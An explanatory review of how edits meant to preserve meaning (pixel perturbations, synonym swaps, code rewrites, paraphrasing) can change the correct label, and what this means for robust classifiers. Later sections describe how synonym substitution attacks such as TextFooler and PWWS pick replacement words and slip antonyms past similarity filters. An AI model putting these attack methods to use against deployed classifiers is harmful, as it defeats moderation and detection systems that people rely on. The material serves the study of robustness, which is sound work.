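# Why edits that preserve meaning can change the correct label, and what this means for robust classifiers

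## What is a meaning-preserving edit, and which label is it supposed to keep?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and everything else, and a digit reader sorts images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. Engineers usually build a classifier from examples instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. They attach a class to each example, called its label, and run a learning algorithm that fits a function f to the labeled examples. Given a new input x, the function returns a class f(x).

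Classifiers built this way can fail under changes that a person would hardly notice. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces much of the interest in these failures to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who produced pairs of images that look the same to people but that a classifier labels differently. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Attackers can make similar changes to text by swapping in synonyms, and to computer code by replacing a line with an equivalent one.

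Making a classifier robust by having it ignore every edit that preserves an input's meaning assumes that these edits also preserve the correct label. Many do, but others change it. Telling them apart requires clear definitions of "meaning" and "correct label", and both are harder to define than they seem.

### True labels and most likely labels

The true label of an input is the class it really belongs to, and what determines that class depends on the task. For pictures of digits, it is human judgment. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, represent this judgment as a "labeling oracle", a function O that takes any image and returns the class human labellers would give it, or a garbage label if they would see no digit there. For deciding whether a program is faulty, the true label may depend on a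 written specification. If the task is to name the programmer who wrote a piece of code, the true label is the person who wrote it, even if every human judge guesses someone else.

The most likely label, unlike the true label, belongs to a recorded form, which is whatever the classifier sees of an input. It is the most common class among inputs with exactly that form. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and a zip tool compresses its owner's files, but a detector that inspects programs without running them may record the same list of features for both. Suppose that 90 of every 100 programs with this list are zip tools and 10 are ransomware. Each program has a definite true label, but the list has only a most likely label, "harmless". A detector that sees only the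 list makes the fewest errors by always answering "harmless", which is wrong for the ten ransomware programs.

### What counts as the same meaning

A semantics-preserving edit is a change that preserves meaning ("semantics") in some stated sense. Fields define meaning so differently that the shared word is a little misleading.

For images, researchers mostly use closeness in pixels as a substitute for preserved meaning. Three distances are common, and all of them can be shown with an image of four grey pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The example edit brightens the first pixel by 0.3, darkens the third by 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

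- The ℓ0 distance counts the changed pixels. Here it is 2.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

A researcher then picks a maximum distance from the original image, called a budget, and treats every image within it as having the same meaning. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by up to eight steps.

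The two budgets allow different sets of edits, and neither takes account of what the photograph shows. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, the most the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 exactly meets the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

A sentence's meaning is most naturally taken to be what it asserts, which philosophers call a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* entry defines propositions as the things that people can share as beliefs and that are primarily true or false, and it records the common view that a proposition is what synonymous sentences share. Language researchers use the looser idea of a paraphrase. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives the usual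 definition of a paraphrase as two pieces of language that carry the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. But researchers don't agree on one definition, and those collected in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) range from the same meaning, through approximately the same meaning, to sentences that merely appear in similar contexts.

On a strict definition, two sentences mean the same if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other is false. Sentences that people accept as paraphrases often fail this test. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators marked sentence pairs for both paraphrase and entailment. Of the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, only 64% had entailment in both directions, while 28% had it in one direction and 8% had none. One of the pairs without entailment equated having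 a higher chance of getting something with getting it. The study deliberately used a relaxed definition of paraphrase, in line with common practice, so the figures reflect the ordinary use of the word rather than careless annotation.

Tests of text classifiers usually rely on human judgment to decide whether an edit preserves meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) propose asking judges how strongly they agree that an edit preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting the edit if the average is at least 4. They warn against asking how "similar" two passages are, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

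Programs look like the clean case. Two programs mean the same if they produce the same output for every input, and an edit preserves semantics if the program behaves identically before and after it. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) lists five typical rewrites:

- renaming a variable
- mirroring a comparison, so that a < b becomes b > a
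- swapping the two branches of an if-else statement
- turning a for loop into a while loop
- partly unrolling a loop, which means writing some of its repetitions out in full

Even for programs, we can't always check whether an edit meets the definition. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auto-SPT* that program equivalence is undecidable, so no procedure can determine whether two programs behave the same way for every possible pair. In practice, they run the original and the rewritten program on a set of test inputs and compare the outputs. A rewrite that changes behaviour only on inputs outside the test set therefore passes as semantics-preserving.

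### The invariance assumption

Call the edits that a defence expects from an attacker its transformation set. The variants of an input are all the inputs that such edits can reach from it or turn into it, in any number of steps. The assumption that so many tests and defences share is then one line long:

label(T(x)) = label(x), for every edit T in the transformation set and every input x.

An edit is label-preserving for a given task if it leaves the true label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues write this condition as O(x\*) = O(x) for an image x and its edited version x\*, and Diochnos and colleagues call it "truth proximity". Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, state the assumption that whole sequences of edits meet this condition, but call it unrealistic and add that many strategies in use violate it.

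Preserving meaning and preserving the label are separate properties of an edit, and whether the first implies the second depends on what the classifier is for. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* with the example of inserting random words into a text. A stray word generally does no harm when the task is to name the topic, since an article about surfing is still about surfing, but it can change the correct label when the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. They conclude that no transformation is label-preserving in itself.

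That example changes the text quite roughly, but Morris and colleagues give one in which the edit preserves the meaning. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" leaves a question's meaning unchanged, but it may change the true label if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English. They treat this as an exception to a sound general rule. How rare such exceptions are depends on how many tasks have labels that depend on something other than what a text asserts.

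A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when the picture is turned upside down. Coulombe (2018), in *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs*, takes this example from a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, along with the letters b and d, which turn into each other when mirrored. Turning the 6 changes only the shape's orientation, so the correct answer for a classifier that counts closed loops is still one, but the correct label for a classifier that reads digits changes from 6 to 9.

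The same picture shows why the assumption has to cover sequences of edits. Ratner and colleagues build large edits out of small ones, such as a fifteen-degree turn from three turns of five degrees. A five-degree turn looks harmless on any digit, but thirty-six of them make the half-turn. If each small turn kept the label of every image, all thirty-six would keep it too. They do not, so at least one turn must change the label, even though no one would pick it out by eye. For text, Coulombe's rule of thumb is to combine no more than two edits, by analogy with the children's game in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes down a line.

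Ratner and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that an edit may make an image unrecognisable but will not turn one class into another. This suited the photographs they looked at, where distortion often made a plane unrecognisable but almost never made it look like a car. The assumption fails when an edit turns a 6 into a 9, because the result is a valid digit from another class.

### Four ways to make a classifier ignore edits

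A classifier is invariant if it gives the same label to every variant of an input. Developers have four main ways to achieve or approximate this.

Data augmentation is the oldest and simplest of these. The developer edits the training examples and adds the edited copies to the training set. Each copy normally gets an inherited label, which is the label of its original, and nobody checks that it is still correct. Pluščec and Šnajder (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, use the word "safety" for the probability that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged. For text, that probability is often below one. Augmentation shows the classifier many examples in which the edit made no difference to the label, but it does not guarantee invariance.

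At each step of adversarial training, an attack searches the transformation set for the variant of each training example on which the current classifier does worst, and the learning algorithm adjusts the classifier to give that variant the original's label. The aim is to find the classifier f that minimises the sum, over the training examples (x, y), of the maximum loss over the allowed edits of x, where loss measures how far the classifier's output is from y. This is the most widely studied defence for images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unedited test images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may edit them within that budget.

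Certification uses a mathematical proof, instead of a search, to show that no edit in the transformation set can change the classifier's answer for a particular input. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a digit classifier that has such a certificate for 87% of its test images, at an ℓ∞ distance of up to 0.4. For those images, the classifier is guaranteed to return the original image's class after any change within that distance.

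With normalisation, the developer rewrites every input into a standard form before passing it to the classifier. A normaliser for code might turn every for loop into a while loop and rename all variables by a fixed scheme. Wang and colleagues train and test their classifier only on these normal forms. If all the variants of a program share one normal form, they get the same label, whatever the classifier has learned. Wang and colleagues also note that a normaliser that maps every input to a single form is perfectly robust but useless, since every input then gets the same label.

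### Robust accuracy and the label it counts

The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a classifier gives the correct label on both the original and every edited version that the rules allow. Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is generally infeasible. Testers run attacks instead, which give an upper bound because they may miss harmful edits. Certificates give a lower bound, often a very loose one.

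The y in this definition is the original input's label, even after the edit. This is one of three options that Diochnos and colleagues describe. One can compare the classifier's answer for the edited input with its own answer for the original, with the original's true label, or with the edited input's true label. For example, suppose the transformation set includes the half-turn, and two classifiers both read an upright 6 correctly. After the turn, one still answers 6 and the other answers 9.

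| What the answer to the turned image has to match | Classifier that answers 6 | Classifier that answers 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer to the original (6) | Pass | Fail |
| The true label of the original (6) | Pass | Fail |
| The true label of the turned image (9) | Fail | Pass |

Robust accuracy uses the definition in the middle row. If the invariance assumption holds and the classifier was right about the original, the three rows always agree. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the last row as the general definition because it is the only one under which a failure always means that the classifier is wrong about the input it was given. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) similarly distinguishes fidelity to the truth from sensitivity of the output to corrupted inputs.

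The field mostly kept the inherited label anyway because it is more practical. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes, scoring an input that way requires only the classifier and the original's correct label, which the test set already supplies. The last row requires the true label of every edited input an attack produces, and for images that means asking people. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets small enough that the true label "should stay the same". They make that judgement in advance, for the budget as a whole. It may well be right for 8/255 on small photographs, but it doesn't show whether the label stays the same after a half-turn, or under a larger budget on simpler pictures.

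When the judgement is wrong, the classifier in the middle column of the table gives the wrong answer on an invariance adversarial example, which is an edited input whose true label has changed while the classifier's answer has not. For example, when a classifier still reads the turned 6 as a 6, robust accuracy counts that answer as correct.

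## How can the correct label change when the meaning does not?

Turning a 6 upside down changes its label because it changes what every reader sees. A label can also change when an edit preserves the meaning, though the reason is less obvious. This can happen in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each one causes a classifier that treats both versions alike to make avoidable errors.

- The label depends on something that the chosen notion of meaning leaves out, such as the tone of a sentence or who wrote it.
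- The classifier sees only a partial record of each input, and a meaningless detail in the record is evidence about the rest.
- The edit changed the meaning after all, and whoever approved it made a mistake.

More careful checking can catch an edit wrongly judged to preserve meaning, but it can't help when the label depends on authorship, because the edit really does preserve the meaning. When a detail serves as evidence for the label, a classifier that ignores it can lose accuracy even if every label is correct.

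### Labels that depend on more than meaning

Suppose a student writes an essay and asks a language model to paraphrase it. The arguments are still the student's, but most of the wording is now the model's. *A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) compares the question of who wrote the result to the old puzzle of a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left.

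They point out that researchers had already answered this question in two incompatible ways. Some paraphrase a text to attack a classifier, and say the classifier has failed if it no longer names the original author. Others have language models paraphrase human texts to collect examples of machine-written text. So the same edit keeps the author label in one body of work and changes it in the other.

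To see how much the choice matters, Tripto and colleagues used seven collections of text, including news articles, scientific abstracts and Yelp reviews. Each collection contained texts from seven sources, which were people and six language models. They trained classifiers on half of the texts to identify the source of a text. Then they had four paraphrasing programs, including ChatGPT, rewrite the other half three times in a row. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier identifies with how often it is right when it names that source.

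The best classifier scored 0.77 on the original texts. When the original author still counted as the correct answer, its score fell to 0.33 after one rewrite by ChatGPT (a drop of 57.1%) and to 0.29 after three. The drop after one rewrite was only 6.9% with ChatGPT as the correct answer for the texts it rewrote. The two calculations differ only in the answer key. In most of the "errors" under the original key, the classifier had attributed the text to ChatGPT.

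A simple classifier based on word frequencies was the weakest of the four on the original texts, with a score of 0.61, but the strongest on ChatGPT's first rewrites, with 0.35. Tripto and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewrites changed the author's style much more than the subject matter.

These scores don't establish who the author is. A high score under one answer key shows that the key matches something the classifier has learned to recognise, here ChatGPT's style, but the key may still be wrong. Which key gives the higher score also varies between datasets. When the task was only to tell human from machine-written text, a detector trained for that task scored higher on news articles if the original label was kept (0.83 against 0.60). On answers from a Reddit forum, it scored higher if the rewriter counted as the author (0.88 against 0.51).

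Tripto and colleagues conclude that the right label depends on the purpose. In a plagiarism dispute over a scientific article, authorship depends on whose ideas the article contains, so a paraphrase does not change the author. When the purpose is to detect machine-written text, the label depends on where the wording came from, which a substantial paraphrase changes.

Light polishing is harder to label. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) started with 300 human texts that predate the wide use of language models. They had five models polish each text at eleven strengths, and discarded versions that scored below 0.85 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. GLTR, a detector that uses word statistics, flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts as machine-written, and 40.87% after GPT-4o made "extremely minor" changes. Three commercial detectors flagged between 32% and 65% when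 Llama 2, an older and smaller model, made the changes.

Saha and Feizi call such flags false positives, so they keep the label "human" for the polished text. That seems right when a model has added a few commas and capitals, but it would be hard to defend when a model has changed three words in four. As with the five-degree turns of the digit, no single step seems to change the label, yet with only two classes the label must either change at some step or stay "human" throughout. The detectors were little help in finding that step. FastDetectGPT, for example, flagged 10.07% of texts when a model had edited 1% of the words and 9.59% when it had edited 75%.

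Saha and Feizi recommend graded labels that reflect how much a model contributed to a text. These remove the sudden jump from human to machine, but almost any polishing then changes the correct label, since every edit moves the text slightly along the scale.

General-purpose language models have similar trouble when used as detectors. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on human-written articles fell from 99.2% to 87.04% after Llama 3 polished them at a 25% setting. Better detectors would reduce such errors, but they wouldn't determine the correct label. A teacher with a complete list of the words a model had changed would still have to decide whether the essay was the student's own work.

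A text's tone, like its authorship, can change while what it asserts stays the same. An emoji at the end of a sentence asserts nothing, but it can turn a neutral remark into a complaint. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore list adding a negative emoji as an edit that may keep or change the label.

### Swapping the group that a comment mentions

Developers of toxicity classifiers sometimes leave part of the meaning out on purpose. These classifiers are meant to detect comments rude enough to make people leave a discussion. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes one that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. In the training data for such classifiers, words like "gay" had appeared relatively often in toxic comments.

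To remove the bias, they wanted the classifier to give nearly the same answer when one identity term replaces another. This swap changes what a sentence asserts, but only by changing which group it mentions. The defence assumes that the group makes no difference to whether a comment is abusive.

Replacing "gay" with "straight" should not change the label of "Some people are gay". It should change the label of "That's so gay", because people use that phrase as an insult and don't use "That's so straight" as one. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Stereotypes also produce them, when a remark that is offensive about one group makes no particular sense about another. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal answers for these pairs can harm the more vulnerable group.

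Their experiments show the harm alongside the benefit. In the most effective of their methods, the training loss includes an extra penalty,

λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the classifier's raw score, x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with identity terms swapped, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 5, the average gap in predicted toxicity between a harmless comment and its swapped versions fell from 0.140 to 0.002. The standard measure of overall performance barely moved.

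The new classifier did worse on toxic comments that mention an identity group. It missed 83 that the old one had caught, and caught 20 that the old one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, while none of the 20 did. The figure of 27 rests on one person's judgement, and the other 56 misses need a different explanation. Still, one would expect this pattern if the classifier had stopped using a word that made some of the comments toxic.

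Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected few asymmetric pairs. This hardly helped. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, compared with 0.010 when the penalty applied to all comments. This happened because training had pushed the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms close together. The classifier had learned to ignore the difference between two terms in non-toxic comments, so it could barely use that difference in toxic ones. On a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, their average similarity was 0.25 in the original classifier and 0.81 in one trained with the penalty on non-toxic comments alone and λ = 5.

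### What a choice of words conveys

Identity swaps are coarse edits, but wording can affect the correct label even between the closest synonyms.

The philosopher Benson Mates made this point in 1950 about synonyms inside reports of belief. A standard example starts with the true sentence "Nobody doubts that whoever believes the visit lasted a fortnight believes the visit lasted a fortnight." Changing only the last "a fortnight" to "fourteen days" may well make the sentence false, because somebody may doubt that everyone who believes the first believes the second, perhaps after meeting people who are unsure how long a fortnight is. The logician Alonzo Church replied that such a person doubts something about English words, not about anyone's beliefs concerning the visit. If Mates is right, a classifier that sorts statements into true and false can't treat synonyms as interchangeable everywhere.

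McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report a similar argument by Geurts. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. If a programme will save 200 of them, the other 400 will die. But saying it is good that 200 people will be saved is very different from saying it is good that 400 will die. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this difference in meaning alone justifies different decisions. They think the justification depends on whether the choice of wording gives the listener information.

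Decision researchers call their version of the invariance assumption "description invariance", meaning that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. People often violate it. For instance, they rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". According to a common explanation, summarised by Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), the ratings differ because "lean" has more pleasant associations, which would make the difference a bias.

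Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, dispute this. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, but if people tend to mention fat when there is more of it than usual, a shopper who hears "25% fat" has evidence that the beef is fattier than usual.

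The argument depends on speakers choosing their words this way, which Sher and McKenzie tested in an experiment described in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and then reported the outcome. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the less common colour could come up often. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants described the result by the number of black outcomes if black was the rare colour on the die, compared with 36% if black was the common colour. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

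A listener can work backwards from such a habit. Suppose that someone knows the rolls came out three and three, and at first thinks it equally likely that black was the rare or the common colour. By Bayes' rule, a report that "black came up three times" raises the probability that black was rare to

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

A report that "white came up three times" lowers the probability to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21. Both reports describe the same result but support opposite guesses about the die.

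Listeners pick up on this kind of signal. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full and one empty glass, and asked them to pour water from the full glass into the empty one and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Either glass would have met either request. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to set down the glass that had started full than those asked for a half-full one. Most were unaware what the experiment was testing.

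Wording can also convey an opinion. In one experiment, participants read about a research team and then described it to a supervisor. The team was either brilliant or hopeless, but its rate of successful projects was the same in both versions. Participants were much more likely to report the success rate, rather than the failure rate, when the team was brilliant. A supervisor who hears the success rate therefore has some reason to think well of the team, beyond the number itself.

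Sher and McKenzie accept that logically equivalent statements support exactly the same conclusions, but they say a rational listener can still respond to them differently, because the listener also knows which words the speaker chose. The fact that a speaker said "half empty" is not equivalent to the fact that the speaker said "half full". A text classifier is in the same position, since its input is a particular string of words.

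The account doesn't explain every effect of wording. McKenzie and colleagues say the evidence supports it for descriptions of a single proportion, but that nobody has yet established it for choices such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. People also disagree about whether wording should influence a decision. In one of the group's newer experiments, participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence the decision.

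Whether an edit changes the label depends on who or what determines the label. Suppose a reviewer writes that a theatre was half full and an editor changes this to half empty. The label may change if it is the impression the sentence gives, but not if it is the reviewer's own opinion, which the edit does not affect. Even when the true label stays the same, the edit may change which label is most likely given the sentence, and so change the best guess for a classifier that sees nothing else.

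### When an edit is evidence

Wang and colleagues illustrate the same split in an appendix to their work on program normalisation, using the zip tools and ransomware that a detector records in the same way. They imagine that the makers of zip tools secretly agree to set their products apart by adding a marker, a pattern in the code that doesn't affect what the program does.

In the earlier example of 90 zip tools and 10 ransomware programs, suppose that 88 of the zip tools adopt the marker and that ransomware authors don't know about it at first.

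| Stage | Programs without the marker | Programs with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses it | 90 zip tools, 10 ransomware: most likely harmless | None |
| After 88 zip tools adopt it | 2 zip tools, 10 ransomware: most likely ransomware | 88 zip tools: most likely harmless |
| After all the ransomware copies it | 2 zip tools: most likely harmless | 88 zip tools, 10 ransomware: most likely harmless |

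When all but two of the zip tools adopt the marker, the most likely label of the old, unmarked form flips from harmless to ransomware. The programs that still have this form have not changed, so the ransomware still encrypts files and the two remaining zip tools still compress them. The label flips because the other zip tools no longer share their record.

Adding the marker changes neither the meaning nor the true label of any program. A marked copy of a zip tool can correctly keep the label "harmless", and a marked copy of ransomware can keep the label "ransomware". Even so, a detector that ignores the marker gives up useful evidence. The best it can do is answer "harmless" every time, which is correct for 90 programs in 100, while a detector that uses the marker is correct for 98.

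This advantage lasts until the ransomware developers find out. Once all ten ransomware programs have the marker, a detector that still relies on it misses all ten and raises false alarms about the two unmarked zip tools. It classifies 88 programs correctly, slightly fewer than the detector that ignored the marker. Retraining on the new data raises that number to 90, because the most likely label is now "harmless" with or without the marker. Wang and colleagues note that the evidence could also disappear without any attack, if zip makers gradually stopped using the pattern.

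The marker is informative only because the two kinds of author use it at different rates, just as "black came up three times" is informative only because speakers choose it more often in some circumstances than in others. McKenzie and colleagues point out that in framing experiments, wording carries no information when the experimenter assigns it at random. An attacker who can add or remove the marker at will can likewise make it uninformative. A defender deciding whether to use the marker therefore has to predict what attackers will do, which inspecting the edit won't reveal. The same problem arises with the coding habits that identify a programmer, since an opponent can imitate or erase them.

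### Edits that change the meaning after all

Sometimes the explanation is simply that the edit changed the meaning, though its designers thought it would not. Wang and colleagues found an example in an existing attack on classifiers that identify a program's author. One of the attack's edits, function inlining, copies a function's body to each place the program calls it and then deletes the function. This can leave the behaviour of a short, self-contained program unchanged, but in a larger project, other files may still call the deleted function, and they will break. Wang and colleagues judged the edit "hardly semantics-preserving" and left it out of the set that their normaliser undoes.

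Some of the edits they kept also need care. One replaces "float" numbers with the more precise type "double". Most programs will behave the same, but a program that prints enough decimal places can print different digits. The designer has to decide whether those digits count as part of the program's behaviour before anyone can check whether the edit preserves meaning.

Words with several senses cause the same kind of mistake in text. A program that replaces every "straight" with "gay" will turn "drive straight home" into nonsense. Garg and colleagues list such illogical substitutions as a separate problem from asymmetric counterfactuals, and the two need different treatment. A program that could tell the senses of "straight" apart would avoid the nonsense, but it would still turn "That's so straight" into an insult, because "straight" has the sense there that the swap is meant to replace.

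Language models make fluent mistakes that are harder to spot. Saha and Feizi told five models to polish 300 texts at eleven strengths while preserving their meaning. This should have produced 16,500 versions, but only 14,413 were left after the similarity check. For Llama 2, nearly two in five were missing. Such a check catches versions that drift far from the original, but it can miss a single changed word that reverses a claim, so researchers who want to count misjudged edits generally ask people to read them.

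### A test for the assumption

The zip tools suggest a test for whether a classifier can safely ignore a set of edits. If learning which variant in a group has occurred would never change which class is most probable, the classifier can give the whole group one answer without losing accuracy.

Let P(y | x) be the share of inputs with the recorded form x that belong to class y. The invariance assumption holds for the most likely label if, within each group of variants, the same class y has the highest P(y | x) for every form x that occurs in the data. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this that adds one edit at a time. When a new edit joins two separate groups, the highest accuracy an invariant classifier can reach falls or stays the same, and it stays the same only if the two groups already shared a most likely label.

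Such a test applies to groups of variants, not to kinds of edit. For example, swapping "gay" and "straight" passes the test in "Some people are gay", where both versions are most likely harmless, but fails it in "That's so gay". The result also depends on the data at a given time. The zip makers' marker fails the test after 88 of them adopt it, then passes again once the marker has been copied into the ransomware.

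The probabilities may change, as long as the same class remains the most probable. Suppose that only 50 of the 90 zip tools had the marker and no ransomware did. Every marked program would then be harmless, as would 80% of the unmarked ones. The marker would be informative about the class, so the two forms would not be equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense, but a detector that ignored it would make no additional errors.

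A classifier that ignores the marker might still make worse errors, because the test counts every error equally. Suppose a company considers a missed ransomware program six times as bad as a false alarm. It should then block any group of programs in which more than one in seven is ransomware. That rule would block the unmarked programs, 20% of which are ransomware, and admit the marked ones. If the company ignored the marker, it would see a single group with 10% ransomware and admit everything.

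A pass also doesn't establish the true label of any particular input. If a synonym swap changes the true label of one text in twenty, the most likely label can stay the same even though that text's inherited label is now wrong.

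## How often do word substitutions and paraphrases change the label of a text?

A film review classifier correctly labelled "the acting is amateurish" as negative. An attack program then replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier changed its label to positive. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) report this example in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers. The attack counts as a success because the label changed, even though the new label is correct for the new text.

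Attacks like this produce many edited texts, and several research groups have paid people to read a sample of them. The results give some idea of how often a word substitution changes the label, but the rates vary widely, partly because the groups asked their readers different questions.

### How an attack chooses its words

Synonym substitution attacks usually start from a text that the classifier labels correctly, as Chiang and Lee (2022) describe in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*

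1. The attack lists possible replacements for each word.
2. It ranks the words by how much they matter to the classifier, for instance by hiding each one and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls.
3. It replaces words in that order, trying different candidates from the lists.
4. After each replacement, an automatic filter checks whether the new text is still close enough to the old one.
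5. The attack stops when a text passes the filter and changes the classifier's answer.

Attacks find candidate replacement words in different ways. PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database of English word senses. TextFooler represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that place each word at a point in space, and picks the words nearest the original. BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict which words would fit in the original word's position.

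The filter is usually another model, called a sentence encoder, which turns each version of the text into a vector. The attack then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It rejects the new text if the similarity is below a threshold. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, list thresholds of 0.936 for BAE, 0.878 for TextFooler and only 0.2 for BERT-Attack. PWWS has no such filter.

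### Why the filter lets opposites through

Sentence encoders learn largely by predicting words or sentences from the surrounding text. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue that this training makes encoders poor at recognising opposites. "Good" and "bad" both fit into "This movie is so ...", so training tends to give them similar representations.

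The encoder that TextFooler and BAE use gave a similarity score of 0.90 to "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad". It gave a score of 0.89 to "so good" and "so tasty", although Herel and colleagues consider the two phrases close in meaning. Any threshold that rejects the change to "bad" would therefore also reject the change to "tasty".

Chiang and Lee found the same weakness on a larger scale. They took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced the same words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The similarity scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms. Even when they put in up to ten random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher.

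TextFooler also checks each substitution by comparing the vectors of the old and new words. These vectors are "counter-fitted", meaning that their designers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee tested this check on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. It scored 0.98 for telling synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 for telling synonyms that match the word's sense in the text from those that don't.

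The more common problem is that the replacement is a synonym of the original word in a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would be a fair replacement. WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news texts and found that 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense and only 20.2% were synonyms in the right one.

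The other sources of candidates did even worse by this standard. Out of 30 candidates for a word, the counter-fitted vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT supplied 0.08 or 0.14, depending on how the attack used it. WordNet records no relation between most of the candidates and the original word. Some of these may still be acceptable in context, since Chiang and Lee checked candidates using WordNet and an automatic guess at each word's sense, without human judges.

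Hauser and colleagues found another gap in TextFooler's filter. After each replacement, the filter compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When the researchers kept the threshold but compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news texts and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

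So when an attack is counted as successful, either the classifier or the filter may have made the mistake. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls a text that the filter wrongly accepts a second-order adversarial example. In one case, a classifier correctly judged that "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack then changed the statement to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly labeled the pair a contradiction. An attack that relied on the filter would have counted this correct answer as an error.

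To compare the two kinds of mistake, Morris ran one attack that swapped in synonyms to fool classifiers and another that swapped in three antonyms to fool the filter. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often, and Morris took this as a sign that most reported attacks may be genuine classifier errors. But this comparison counts every success of the synonym attack as genuine. Some of the synonyms, which came from WordNet, probably had the wrong sense, even though a language model screened out replacements that were unlikely in context.

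### How often people think the meaning survives

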